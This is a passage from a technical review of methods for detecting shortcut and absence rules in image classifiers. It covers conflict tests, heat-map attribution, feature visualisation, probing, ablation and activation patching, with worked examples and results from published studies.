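In another experiment, a real robot had to place a cup on the left or right. In training, a green cup always went to the right and a purple cup to the left. When the researchers swapped the colours, SmolVLA succeeded in 77.5% of trials and never took the shortcut. They then repeated the training with a second cue, a blue towel in the background whenever the cup went left. With the cues swapped, SmolVLA's shortcut rate rose from 0% to 27.5%, and SmolVLA-V1's rose from 17.5% to 100%. A controller can therefore ignore one cue but follow a combination of two. Each condition had only one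 trained controller and 40 swapped trials. Even SmolVLA's result of 0 out of 40 is compatible with a true shortcut rate of up to about 9%.

### When the test misleads

A network may fail on edited pictures because they are unfamiliar, not because the rules conflict. Every training picture in the sign task has a filler, so a picture without one is unfamiliar. One control is to test the network on a different question about the same pictures. Puebla and Bowers also trained their networks to classify whether the lower object was to the right or left of the upper one. The networks did this almost perfectly even on the four new families, so they could locate the shapes, and their failure was specific to judging sameness. In the sign task, the designers could add a second output for whether the sign is to the left of the disc and check that this output is still accurate without a filler.

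Unfamiliar pictures can also shift all of a network's scores up or down. Suppose the score is d + 3·(1 − 2r). Without a filler, the score is 4 when the sign is above and 2 when it is below, so the network always answers yes. Its accuracy is 50%, but its AUC is 1, because every picture with the sign above scores higher than every picture with the sign below. The designers should report both measures, since the score can separate the two cases even when the network's answers do not.

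The control for recolouring is a colour change of the same size that should not affect the answer, such as from green to yellow. If turning the filler yellow changes as many answers as turning it red, the network is reacting to the edit rather than to red specifically.

Even a network that compares heights may make mistakes when a picture contains an extra square. Suppose the designers add a red square beside the green filler in 100 pictures with the sign above, and 40 answers change from yes to no. They should then repeat the test with a yellow square of the same size in the same place. If 38 answers change again, the extra object is probably distracting the network, but if only 2 change, the color red is responsible.

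When the sign is below and the filler is green, a network that follows the absence rule wrongly answers yes. Adding a red square should correct its answer to no. A distracting object would not normally improve accuracy, so an improvement here is strong evidence that the network follows the absence rule.

Even a network that passes all these tests may use a shortcut that nobody tested. Funke and colleagues found one possible shortcut after training ResNet-50 to detect whether a picture contained a closed outline among distractor lines. The network got 99.95% right on new pictures of the same kind. They then trained BagNet-33, which can use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels and so cannot follow a whole outline. It still got close to 90% right. BagNet-33 had in effect learned an absence rule, treating the absence of a short line's end as evidence that the outline was closed. Such ends appeared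 in open outlines but not in the distractors, whose lines were all longer.

To find out whether ResNet-50 did the same, the researchers used pictures whose distractors also contained short lines. BagNet-33 failed on these pictures, but ResNet-50 did well, so it did not depend heavily on this shortcut. Yet its accuracy dropped to about chance when the lines changed in width or colour, so it had not learned a general rule for closed outlines either. These failures did not show what it had learned instead.

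As a control, the designers should test every rule the audit found, not only the most obvious one. In the sign task, a network that ignores colour might still rely partly on whether the sign is in the upper half of the picture. The designers can test this by placing both objects in the upper half with the sign below the disc, and both in the lower half with the sign above it. On all of these pictures, the relation rule gives the right answer and the upper-half rule gives the wrong one. The filler's colour should be random so that a network cannot pass by using colour.

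## What heat maps and generated images show when the evidence is missing

Conflict pictures reveal only the shortcuts that somebody thought to test, so researchers also use explanation methods, which might reveal a rule that nobody suspected. The most common method for pictures is attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it raised or lowered a chosen output. A heat map shows these scores as colours over the picture. It cannot easily show an absence rule, because a missing feature has no pixels to colour.

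### Integrated Gradients

Attribution needs something to compare the picture with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Their method, Integrated Gradients, compares the picture with a baseline, usually a completely black image. The attribution of input i is

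IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output to explain, x is the picture and x′ is the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the picture fades in from black. The derivative measures how quickly F changes with input i at each point of the fade. The integral averages these rates, and the method multiplies the average by the total change in input i.

The averaging is necessary because a network may stop responding to an input that has already had its full effect. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so a plain gradient gives x an attribution of 0. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

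This equals the whole rise in f, as it should, because the attributions of all the inputs always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of requirements single out Integrated Gradients, but that each fixes the type of path in advance. The user also has to choose the baseline, and this choice matters a great deal for absence rules.

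The neuron z = 1 − 2r from the sign task has r as its input, and its derivative is −2 everywhere. The baseline is a black image, which contains no red, so the baseline value of r is 0. If the filler is red, r is 1 and its attribution is (1 − 0) × (−2) = −2. If there is no red, the attribution is (0 − 0) × (−2) = 0. In the network that processes each pixel separately and averages the results, each of the 16 red pixels gets −0.125, an equal share of the −2, while every pixel in a picture without red gets 0.

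The heat map for a correct "yes" is therefore blank, even though the network used the absence rule to reach that answer. The method is working as designed, but the neuron's value is 1 for both the picture and the black image, so there is no difference to distribute. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline scores close to zero. The black image would fail this check because it scores as high as any picture can.

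A heat map can be more misleading when another feature supplies the positive potential than when it is blank, because a blank map at least looks odd. For z = g − r, a green filler gets an attribution of 1, which suggests the presence rule. For z = s − 2r, the sign gets an attribution of 1 in every picture, although the sign's position doesn't affect the output.

A different baseline can make the absence visible. Suppose the baseline is a copy of the picture with a red square added in an empty corner. Then r goes from 1 to 0 along the path, so its attribution is (0 − 1) × (−2) = 2, and the heat map highlights the empty corner. By completeness, this number is the change in the score when the square is removed. The method therefore gives the same information as pasting in a red square and watching the score, and someone must already suspect that red matters before choosing this baseline.

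### A watermark and a missing patch

Heat maps have exposed shortcuts that rely on something present in the image. The best-known case is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two systems that recognised horses very accurately in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors. The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the system until every pixel has a share of it.

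The network's heat map highlighted the horse and its rider, but the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019), the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC competition had overlooked these tags for years.

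Neural networks can learn the same shortcut. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained a network to separate horse photographs from a general collection, and the network's heat maps also highlighted the watermark.

People inspecting maps one at a time can still miss a shortcut, so Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar maps automatically. The maps for the horse photographs fell into four groups. One highlighted the horse and its rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and the last two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. Grouping also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that nobody had noticed when looking through the maps by hand. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the uniform blue strips that the researchers' software had added to make the pictures square.

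The tag and the blue strips were both in the pictures whose answers they influenced. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, describe a case where the influential feature was missing. They trained a network to tell sheep from cows, with a red square in the corner of the sheep pictures. The test pictures had no square, and the network often misclassified sheep as cows. For one of these misclassified sheep, they used Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions whose features contribute most to an answer. It highlighted mainly the sheep, since the square that would have changed the answer was not there.

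Bacha and George found the square by searching the training pictures instead. For each one, they calculated how training on it would change the network's weights, and compared that with the change the test picture would produce. The most influential training pictures were sheep with red squares. They then scored the pixels of those pictures by their effect on the comparison, which highlighted the square. This approach needs access to the training data, but nobody has to suspect the square beforehand.

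### Attribution for the other answer

Hesse and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, non-target attribution, in which the researcher explains "yes" on pictures where the answer is no as well as on pictures where it is yes. The "no" pictures contain the feature that counts against "yes", so that feature can receive a negative score. In the sign task, the red filler receives the −2 calculated above. The method requires keeping the sign of the score, which many attribution methods discard.

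They tried this on a network they had trained to detect green pixels. When a picture had no green, the ordinary map for "no green pixel" highlighted the red and blue pixels, which supply the positive potential. A reader could easily conclude that the network looks for red and blue. When a picture had a green pixel, the map for the same output gave that pixel a negative score. As a check, they added a green pixel to pictures that had none. The map for "no green pixel" had no negative parts before the change and clearly negative parts after it.

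Explaining only one of a network's scores can still miss the rule. Consider two networks for the sign task. Network A has a "yes" score of 1 − 2r and a "no" score fixed at 0. Network B is the earlier one that answers yes by default, with a "yes" score fixed at 1 and a "no" score of 2r. They give the same answer to every picture, but red gets different attributions:

| Score explained | Picture | Network A | Network B |
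|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Without red | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | With red | −2 | 0 |
| No | With red | 0 | 2 |
| Yes minus no | With red | −2 | −2 |

A heat map for the correct answer reveals red in network B but not in network A, and a heat map for the other answer does the reverse. A heat map for the difference between the two answers' scores reveals red in both networks. With Integrated Gradients, subtracting one of the first two maps from the other gives this third map.

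A negative score for red also does not show whether red decides the answer. In the earlier network that adds up the two rules, red gets the same negative score however much the relation counts, so the heat map for red cannot show which rule determines the answer when they conflict.

Counterfactual explanations look for a change to the picture that would change the answer. Hesse and colleagues applied a method by Goyal and others that swaps patches between pictures from different classes. It correctly found that replacing the green pixel changed the network's answer. But a swap removes one thing and inserts another, so it could not show whether the network had relied on green being present, on green being absent, or on both. Recolouring the filler in the sign task likewise fails to distinguish between the two colour rules.

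### Searching for what lowers a neuron

Researchers also study a neuron by looking for inputs that activate it strongly, which is called feature visualisation. They can generate such an input by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels step by step, or they can search a collection for the patches with the highest activation. Neither method is informative for z = 1 − 2r, because a black image reaches the maximum value of 1 as easily as a picture of the sign above the disc.

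Hesse and colleagues search for the lowest activation instead:

x̂ = argminₓ z(x)

Searching for the image that minimises z = 1 − 2r produces a picture with red in it. The search has to use the value of z before the ReLU, because the ReLU turns all negative values into zero. In the green-pixel network, the patches that most activated the "no green pixel" output showed other colours, and the patch that activated it least showed the green pixel.

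The same search can help distinguish an absence from a relation. If a neuron computes the height of the sign minus the height of the disc, its lowest value comes from a picture with the sign at the bottom and the disc at the top, and the filler's colour makes no difference. If a neuron combines both rules, the search returns a picture with the sign below the disc and red present, but this does not show which rule matters more.

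### Tests on photographs

Hesse and colleagues then used this search on three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories: the convolutional networks VGG19 and ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classifier, the researchers took the 100 photographs that activated it most, pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner, and measured its activation again. The averages were:

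| Patch pasted in | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random patch | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Patch that activates the channel most | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Patch that activates the channel least | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, a random patch lowered the activation by 10% and the least activating patch lowered it by 68%. With patches of 64 by 64 pixels, the average fell below zero. In ResNet-50, the effect was strong in the first and last of the four blocks tested, but much weaker in the middle two.

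For the convolutional networks, some of this fall results from how the test works. The researchers measured the average activation over the whole picture and chose patches with very low activation, so pasting one in should lower the average. The test does show that a patch's activation stays low when it is moved to a new photograph. The evidence for the transformer is weaker because the part of the network that summarises the whole picture hardly reacted to the patches, so the researchers had to use the lowest activation anywhere in the picture.

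They also tested the logical labels that Mu and Andreas proposed in 2020, in which NOT marks a concept that does not overlap with the regions where a neuron is active. Pasting in the concept marked by NOT had almost the same effect as pasting in a random patch. In VGG19 the average was 2.51 with the concept and 2.53 with a random patch, and in ResNet-50 it was 0.15 with either.

Suppose a neuron detects cats, and the only animals in the photographs are cats and dogs. "Animal and NOT dog" then perfectly describes the regions where the neuron is active. But the neuron may have no connection to anything that detects dogs, in which case adding a dog would not change its activation.

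Hesse and colleagues measured how common suppression is by counting the channels whose activation differed significantly between the least activating patches and random ones. They found a significant difference in 512 of 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. These high shares are unsurprising because the definition of an encoded absence requires so little, and a significant difference can also be small.

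Some of the suppressing patches seem useful for telling similar categories apart. One ResNet-50 channel that was important for recognising Border Collies had low activation for patches of Leonbergers, another dog breed. This could help the network rule out Leonbergers. But the researchers hand-picked three of the eight least activating patches to make their examples clearer, and the full sets for two of the channels showed several unrelated things.

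The most relevant experiment tested whether suppression changes answers. For every validation photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, the researchers found the channel that contributed most to the answer and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches around the photograph's border. The answer changed for 84% of photographs, compared with 8% when the patches were random.

However, a patch that suppresses the Border Collie channel may also show a Leonberger, which would be direct evidence for a different answer. The researchers therefore repeated the test without allowing any neuron's activation to rise above its original value. The suppressing patches then changed the answer for 8.2% of photographs, compared with 3.5% for random patches. The difference between the two kinds of patch shrank from 76 percentage points to 4.7.

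Most of the original effect therefore depended on some activations rising, which a pure absence would not require. Networks still appear to encode absences widely, but it is much less certain that they widely use those absences to choose an answer. The 4.7 points are evidence that suppression alone sometimes changes an answer. Hesse and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate because they chose the patches using only one channel per photograph, and using more would probably strengthen the effect.

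Non-target attribution also takes a lot of computation with 1,000 categories, because each photograph could need a map for every wrong answer. To save time, the researchers calculated maps only for the ten photographs containing a channel's least activating patches. The average negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 for ten random photographs. They attribute the high figure for random photographs to similar suppressing features and to noise in the method. A negative region is therefore a reason to run a test, such as adding or removing the feature, before drawing a conclusion.

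### Maps of pairs

Even a reliable heat map scores each region separately, but a relation involves at least two regions. Suppose the map for a sign-task network highlights both the sign and the disc. The network may be comparing their heights, or it may only be checking whether the sign is in the upper half and the disc in the lower half. The map could look the same in both cases.

Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, tried to solve this problem with a method called Taylor-CAM. It starts from the importance that Grad-CAM gives to each region and calculates how much that importance would change if another region changed:

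Sᵢⱼ = ∂(importance of region i)/∂(region j)

For example, a yield sign means "stop" when a car is passing and "go" when the road is empty, so the importance of the sign depends on whether a car is present. The output is a list of region pairs, ordered by the size of this effect.

The researchers tested the method on a network that answered questions about six coloured shapes, such as which shape was closest to the green one. For 20 pictures per question, they checked whether the method's highest-ranked pair matched the two objects that mattered. For Grad-CAM, they compared its two highest-ranked regions with those objects.

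| Question | Taylor-CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Which shape is closest? | 90% | 35% |
| Which shape is furthest? | 55% | 50% |
| How many have the same shape? | 60% | 40% |

Ten people then tried to guess the question from the highlighted regions alone. They recognised the "closest" question 76% of the time with Taylor-CAM and 44% of the time with Grad-CAM.

Taylor-CAM also found what seems to be a real absence rule. In another task, rectangles stood for cars, triangles for signs, and red triangles for yield signs. The correct answer was "stop" if the picture had both a car and a yield sign, and "go" otherwise. In some pictures, Taylor-CAM paired the yield sign with a car, as expected. In others, it paired one car with all the other cars.

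Lerman and colleagues concluded that the network was checking that there was a car but no red car. No two objects in a picture had the same colour, so if none of the cars was red, the red object had to be the yield sign. The missing red car was not on the map, so the researchers inferred it from the pairs of cars and what they knew about the colours. A picture with a red car and a yield sign would test the explanation, because the correct answer would be "stop" but the absence rule would give "go".

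Lerman and colleagues point out that the method can miss a relation if changing an object would not change the answer. For example, if the furthest and second-furthest circles are both blue, the furthest one hardly matters to a question about its colour. When the answer in the car task was "go", the method usually found no pairs or paired a region with its immediate neighbours.

The mixed second derivative can also miss a simple comparison. Suppose a network's score is t − b, where t is the height of the sign and b is the height of the disc. Raising t by 1 always raises the score by 1, whatever b is, so the mixed second derivative is zero and the two heights do not appear to interact. Converting the score into a probability generally makes that derivative nonzero, but it does so for any two features that affect the score, whether or not the network compares them.

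### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Researchers who knew what to look for made most of these examples. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures for one answer. They counted a network as faulty if adding this signal to other pictures changed the prediction to that answer more than 85% of the time, and as sound if no signal did so more than 10% of the time.

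They then compared heat maps using a similarity score, on which 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. These are the results of Integrated Gradients for hand X-rays and the hospital tag:

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged X-rays, compared with a map of only the tag | 0.67 |
| Faulty and sound networks on untagged X-rays | 0.35 |
| Sound network on tagged X-rays, compared with a map of only the tag | 0.46 |

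The heat maps highlighted the tag when it was in the picture and the network used it. But they also partly highlighted the tag when the network ignored it, which would be a false alarm. None of the heat-map methods reliably handled the blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that maps of untagged pictures would not alert anyone to the fault. The score of 0.35 does not establish this by itself. It means that the faulty and sound networks produced rather different maps, but it does not measure whether a person could tell which map came from the faulty one.

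In a more direct test, 200 participants saw a dog classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. Only some knew about the possible signals. For faulty networks, the median rating among those who did not know was 3 with each of the three types of explanation and 4 with none. Among those who did know, it was still 3 with heat maps and fell to 2 only with TCAV, which measures how sensitive an answer is to a concept that the user names. Explanations made people more cautious, but those who did not know what to look for did not clearly reject the faulty networks.

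Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people notice. They also criticised the similarity scores. In one of their tests, the similarity between heat maps from faulty and sound networks was 0.991 when the maps were ideal and 0.996 when they were pure noise, so the score could hardly distinguish a perfect method from a useless one.

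They replaced the human reader with a trained classifier. For each type of signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using heat maps from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on maps from the other 30 of each. With pictures of three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time, even on pictures that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class associated with it. With simple flat shapes, it was right on such pictures between 59% and 69% of the time.

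So a heat map can contain traces of a shortcut even when the relevant feature is missing from the picture. But the classifier had learned from 140 networks with known faults of the same type, so it could not have detected a shortcut that nobody had thought of. Nobody has yet turned this result into a general test.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) groups heat maps to find several shortcuts in the same network. The method compares the network under investigation with two others. One predicts the suspected shortcut attribute, and the other learns the original task from data in which that attribute is roughly balanced. The method divides each picture into a grid and ranks the cells by attribution. It then looks for cells where the investigated network agrees with the attribute network in ways the balanced network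 does not explain, and groups pictures with similar patterns.

In the sign task, the attribute would be the presence of red. When the filler is red, network B's map for "no" and the attribute network's map would both highlight it, so the method could mark the red square as a shortcut. If the maps explain raw scores, the method could not do this for network A, because network A's "no" score never changes and its map is blank. When there is no red, neither network's map for "yes" has anything red to highlight, so grouping thousands of such maps cannot recover that feature.

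The method also uses only non-negative attributions for the predicted answer, so it leaves out the negative scores that would reveal the absence. In principle, it could use signed maps for both answers, but someone would still have to name red as the suspected attribute and supply balanced training pictures. For the sign task, that means drawing the conflict pictures that the original program never produced.

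## Reading and changing what happens inside the network

A network that relies on a feature's absence must contain a detector for that feature and a default that the detector can override, even though the missing feature leaves nothing to highlight in the picture. Researchers can look for these parts by reading the weights or by probing, which means training a small classifier on the network's activations. They can also remove a part (ablation) or copy an activation from one picture's run into another's (activation patching). Ablation and patching give better evidence of what determines the answer because they change the computation, while reading and probing show only what the network could be using.

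### Reading the weights

If a network is small enough, reading its weights can show which rule it follows. In the sign task, z = 1 − 2r and z = 2g − 1 give the same output on every training picture, but a neuron computing the first takes its input from the red detector, while a neuron computing the second takes its input from the detector for green, yellow and purple. Anyone who can identify the two detectors can therefore tell the absence rule from the presence rule without making a new test picture.

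A weight alone does not show how much an input matters, because that also depends on how much the input varies. Suppose an output gives a relation signal a weight of 5 and a colour signal a weight of 1. If the relation signal is always 0.1 or −0.1 and the colour signal is always 1 or −1, the relation moves the output by 0.5 in either direction and colour moves it by 1, so colour decides every conflict picture despite its smaller weight.

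Large networks have too many weights to read in this way, so some researchers train networks with fewer. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers isolated a circuit, a small set of parts and connections that can do the task without the rest of the network. The circuit for closing a string (a piece of quoted text) had 12 parts and 9 connections, few enough to show in one diagram, and did the task almost perfectly.

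Removing weights after training seems to help less. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed individual weights from a trained vision transformer. The remaining weights split more cleanly into clusters, but the computation did not become more modular.

### What a probe can find

A linear probe takes the activations z₁, z₂ and so on from one layer and predicts some fact about the picture from a weighted sum:

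probability = 1/(1 + exp(−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + c)))

Researchers fit only the probe's numbers (the w's and c) and leave the network unchanged. If the probe is accurate on new pictures, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

The pictures used to train a probe need as much care as those used to test a network. On the original sign-task pictures, a probe for "the sign is above the disc" can score 100% by reading the red detector. The training pictures need to come from all four cells, so that colour no longer predicts position.

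Even on such pictures, an accurate probe doesn't show that the network compares anything. Suppose one neuron's activation is the height of the sign and another's is the height of the disc. A probe with weights of 1 and −1 can predict the relation perfectly by subtracting one height from the other, even if the network never compares them.

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) examines why vision-language models raise false alarms when they check pictures of construction sites for workers in danger of being struck. In Qwen2.5-VL, probes could detect a worker with an AUC above 0.95 from about the eighth layer of the part that processes images. Probes for whether the worker was near or far from the excavator reached at most about 0.70 in that part and 0.823 in the part that processes language. The models' answers reflected less of this information than the probes could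 extract, so the errors arose after the relation was available.

No single feature represented the relation. Among the features extracted with sparse autoencoders, the best one for the worker had an AUC of 0.857, but the best one for the relation had only 0.548, close to chance. Someone who looked only for a dedicated "near" feature would have concluded that the model did not represent distance.

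A probe can also miss information that the model uses. In *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the attention maps of Qwen3-VL-4B, which record how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. The model correctly answered 92.1% of multiple-choice questions about which way an arrow pointed, but at every layer the probes did little better than chance at identifying the direction. This may be because the researchers averaged the maps over the whole layer, which may have erased the direction, or because the direction is in activations that the maps do not record.

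The mismatch was reversed for questions about which objects an arrow connected. The probes did comparatively well, but the model was right only 51.2% of the time. Geetha and colleagues accept that probing alone cannot establish what a model relies on.

### Removing a part of the network

To ablate a neuron, researchers replace its activation with a fixed value, usually zero, and check whether the answers change. If a network for the sign task computes z = 1 − 2r, where r is the output of the red detector, fixing r at zero makes z equal to 1 for every picture, so the network always answers yes. Its score on the original test set falls from 100% to 50%. Ablating the red detector would not affect a network that only compares heights.

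But a network can use a neuron even if ablating it changes no answers. For example, the mixture z = g − r answers yes when z is above zero. With r fixed at zero, z is 1 for a green filler and 0 for a red one, so every answer stays the same. The network normally uses both detectors, but either one is enough on these pictures.

Ablation can also cause the opposite mistake by pushing activations outside their normal range. The mixed neuron n = r + s is 1 in pictures without red and 2 in pictures with it. Let z = 3 − 2n, and suppose the network's score is 2d + z, where d is 1 for above and −1 for below. Since z is normally 1 or −1, the relation decides the answer in every conflict picture. Setting n to zero raises z to 3, a value it never has in training. The score for a picture with the sign below becomes −2 + 3 = 1, so a correct no turns into a yes, and colour appears to decide the answer.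 Setting n to 1, its normal value without red, gives −2 + 1 = −1, and the answer is still no.

Absence rules are also hard to find by ablation. In a picture without red, the red detector is already at zero, so ablating it has no effect. A researcher who examines only the neurons that are active when the network answers yes will never test the detector that answer depends on. Listing the strongest activations or keeping only positive contributions misses that detector too.

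### Two networks with secret rules

Researchers rarely know in advance which rule a network has learned, so their explanations are hard to check. In 2023, the researcher Stephen Casper released two small trained networks as a public challenge. Contestants had to explain how each network worked and find the secret rule that had produced its training labels. Two researchers solved the first and largely solved the second.

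The first network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes, and Casper supplied one picture of a 1 as a hint. The solvers began with the weights of the last layer, which show how each of its 200 input neurons affects the answer. They then generated pictures that strongly activated each neuron. They concluded that 48 neurons detected similarity to the hint, 31 detected similarity to its negative (the same picture with black and white swapped), and the other 121 did nothing.

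All the working neurons pushed the answer towards class 1, so the network chose class 0 by default when a picture resembled neither the hint nor its negative closely enough. The sign-task network that answers yes unless it detects red works the same way.

The solvers' first ablation failed because they set the neurons to zero. The neurons that detected the negative had values below zero when they detected nothing, so setting them to zero raised those values and moved almost every picture into class 1. The solvers then used each neuron's lowest value in the dataset instead. For pictures that resembled the hint, removing the neurons that detected the hint reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the neurons that detected the negative had almost no effect. The reverse was true for pictures that resembled the negative.

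They also ran a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other pictures wherever the explanation implies that this should not matter. About 93% to 94% of the network's answers stayed the same. Casper confirmed that the solvers had found the labelling rule, which depended only on how closely a picture resembled the hint.

The second network received two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and answered 0 or 1. It was right for 98.6% of all possible pairs. The solvers found that it checked two learned patterns and answered 1 when the pair satisfied both. When they scrambled everything irrelevant under this explanation, the network was still right for about 94% of pairs.

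These patterns did not amount to a formula. The network had mostly memorised its training examples in compressed form and filled in the gaps between them. The solvers argued that nobody could recover the labelling rule from the network because the network had never learned it. Casper accepted the solution with this reservation. The same limit applies to the sign task, because taking apart a network that follows the absence rule would reveal a red detector and a default answer but nothing about heights. Only someone who already knew the intended rule could recognise the absence rule as a shortcut.

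### Copying an activation from another picture

Activation patching can test the red detector even when it is at zero, because it supplies a value from a picture that contains red. Suppose a network correctly answers yes to a picture with the sign above and a green filler, and no to a picture with the sign below and a red filler. The researcher runs the network on both pictures and stores all the activations, then reruns the yes-picture with the red detector's activation replaced by the one from the no-picture. This changes r from 0 to 1, and the later layers use the new value. In separate runs, the researcher copies the detector for the other colours, or the heights of the sign and the disc.

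Each rule predicts a different set of answers:

| Copied from the no-picture | Relation rule | Absence rule | Presence rule | Mixture: g − r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red detector | yes | no | yes | no |
| Detector for green, yellow and purple | yes | yes | no | no |
| Heights of the sign and the disc | no | yes | yes | yes |

Patching can also measure how much each rule counts in a network that uses both. Take the earlier score p·d + q·(1 − 2r), with p = 3 and q = 1. The score for the yes-picture is 4. Copying the red detector lowers it to 2, while copying the heights lowers it to −2. The drops are 2 and 6, so the relation counts three times as much as the colour. No test on the training pictures could reveal this ratio.

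The result depends on which two pictures the researcher compares. The pictures above differ in both colour and position, so copying a neuron next to the output would change the answer whatever rule the network uses, and would show only that the neuron carries the answer. To find the parts that carry colour, the researcher should use two pictures that differ only in the filler and copy one part at a time. A yellow filler can again serve as the control.

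A large network may not have a single neuron for height, but it does have features for position. Kim, Kim and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract about 6,600 features from all the layers of vision transformers, and found specialised types for curves and spatial positions. Researchers can patch such features by copying only the part of the activations that lies along certain directions.

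### Inside a network that compares objects

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, used this kind of patching to study how vision transformers determine sameness. In the simpler of their two tasks, a picture contained two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the network had to determine whether both properties matched. In the harder task, a picture contained two pairs of objects, and the network had to determine whether the pairs had the same relation, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. Transformers pretrained on large picture collections with CLIP or DINOv2 reached at least 97% accuracy on both tasks after further training.

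A transformer moves information between parts of a picture through units called attention heads. In the CLIP network, most heads in the first half moved information only within an object. Around the sixth of its 12 layers, heads that moved information between objects became more common. Lepori and colleagues call the first stage perceptual and the second relational. In the harder task, connections within each pair peaked before connections between the two pairs, which is the order the task requires.

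These patterns show where information could flow, so the researchers intervened to find out what the network used. They searched for directions that held an object's colour or shape, and copied only that part from the network's run on another picture. If two objects differed only in colour, giving one the other's colour should change the answer from "different" to "same". This worked in the early layers, for colour and shape separately. From the fifth layer onwards it did no better than chance, so by then changing the properties stored with each object was too late to affect the comparison.

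The researchers then inserted colours and shapes that the network had never encountered. If the network compares any values it receives, it should treat two identical new values as the same. It did this best with sums of two known values, and somewhat with values between two known ones. It had limited success with values sampled one number at a time from the normal range, and none with purely random values. The network's comparison therefore extended beyond memorised objects, but only to values fairly close to familiar ones.

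For the harder task, the researchers trained a probe to tell whether a pair matched. They then added the probe's direction for "different" to the activations of a matching pair, which should reverse the final answer if the network uses that direction. As a control, they added the direction that agreed with the pair's actual relation, which had little effect. Adding the opposite direction reliably reversed the answer at the fifth layer but not in deeper ones, even though the probe was almost perfect from about the fifth layer to the end. One possible reason is that the network had copied the information elsewhere before the deeper layers, since attention from the objects to certain background patches rose sharply after the sixth layer.

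Networks trained from random weights did not clearly develop the two stages, and they did much worse. Lepori and colleagues tried to improve them by adding terms to the training objective. A "separation" term rewarded the network for storing shape and colour in separate parts of an early layer. An "order" term rewarded attention within objects first, then between the objects in a pair, then between pairs.

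| Task | Added terms | Training pictures | New pictures | New combinations of shape and colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | None | 77.3% | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Two objects | Separation | 97.3% | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Two objects | Order | 95.6% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Two pairs | None | 49.2% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Two pairs | Separation | 53.9% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Two pairs | Order | 66.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
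| Two pairs | Both | 95.1% | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either term was enough for the simpler task, but the harder task needed both. With the order term alone, the network improved on its training pictures but stayed at chance on new ones, so it was memorising. These results suggest that a network can fail at a relation either because it stores the objects badly or because it does not connect them. A network for the sign task could fail in the same two ways even if the pictures contained no shortcut.

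### Heads that compete over the answer

A network may also contain both a relational solution and a simpler one. Minegishi and colleagues looked for both in the vision-language models that had to choose between a relational match and a picture that reused the original objects. They measured how similar the activations for the four pictures were at each layer. In the Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion weights, early layers grouped the examples with the picture that reused their objects, and later layers grouped them with the relational match. The switch happened about 45% of the way through the smaller model and 30% of the way through the larger one. It did not happen in a model with 0.8 billion weights, which answered at chance.

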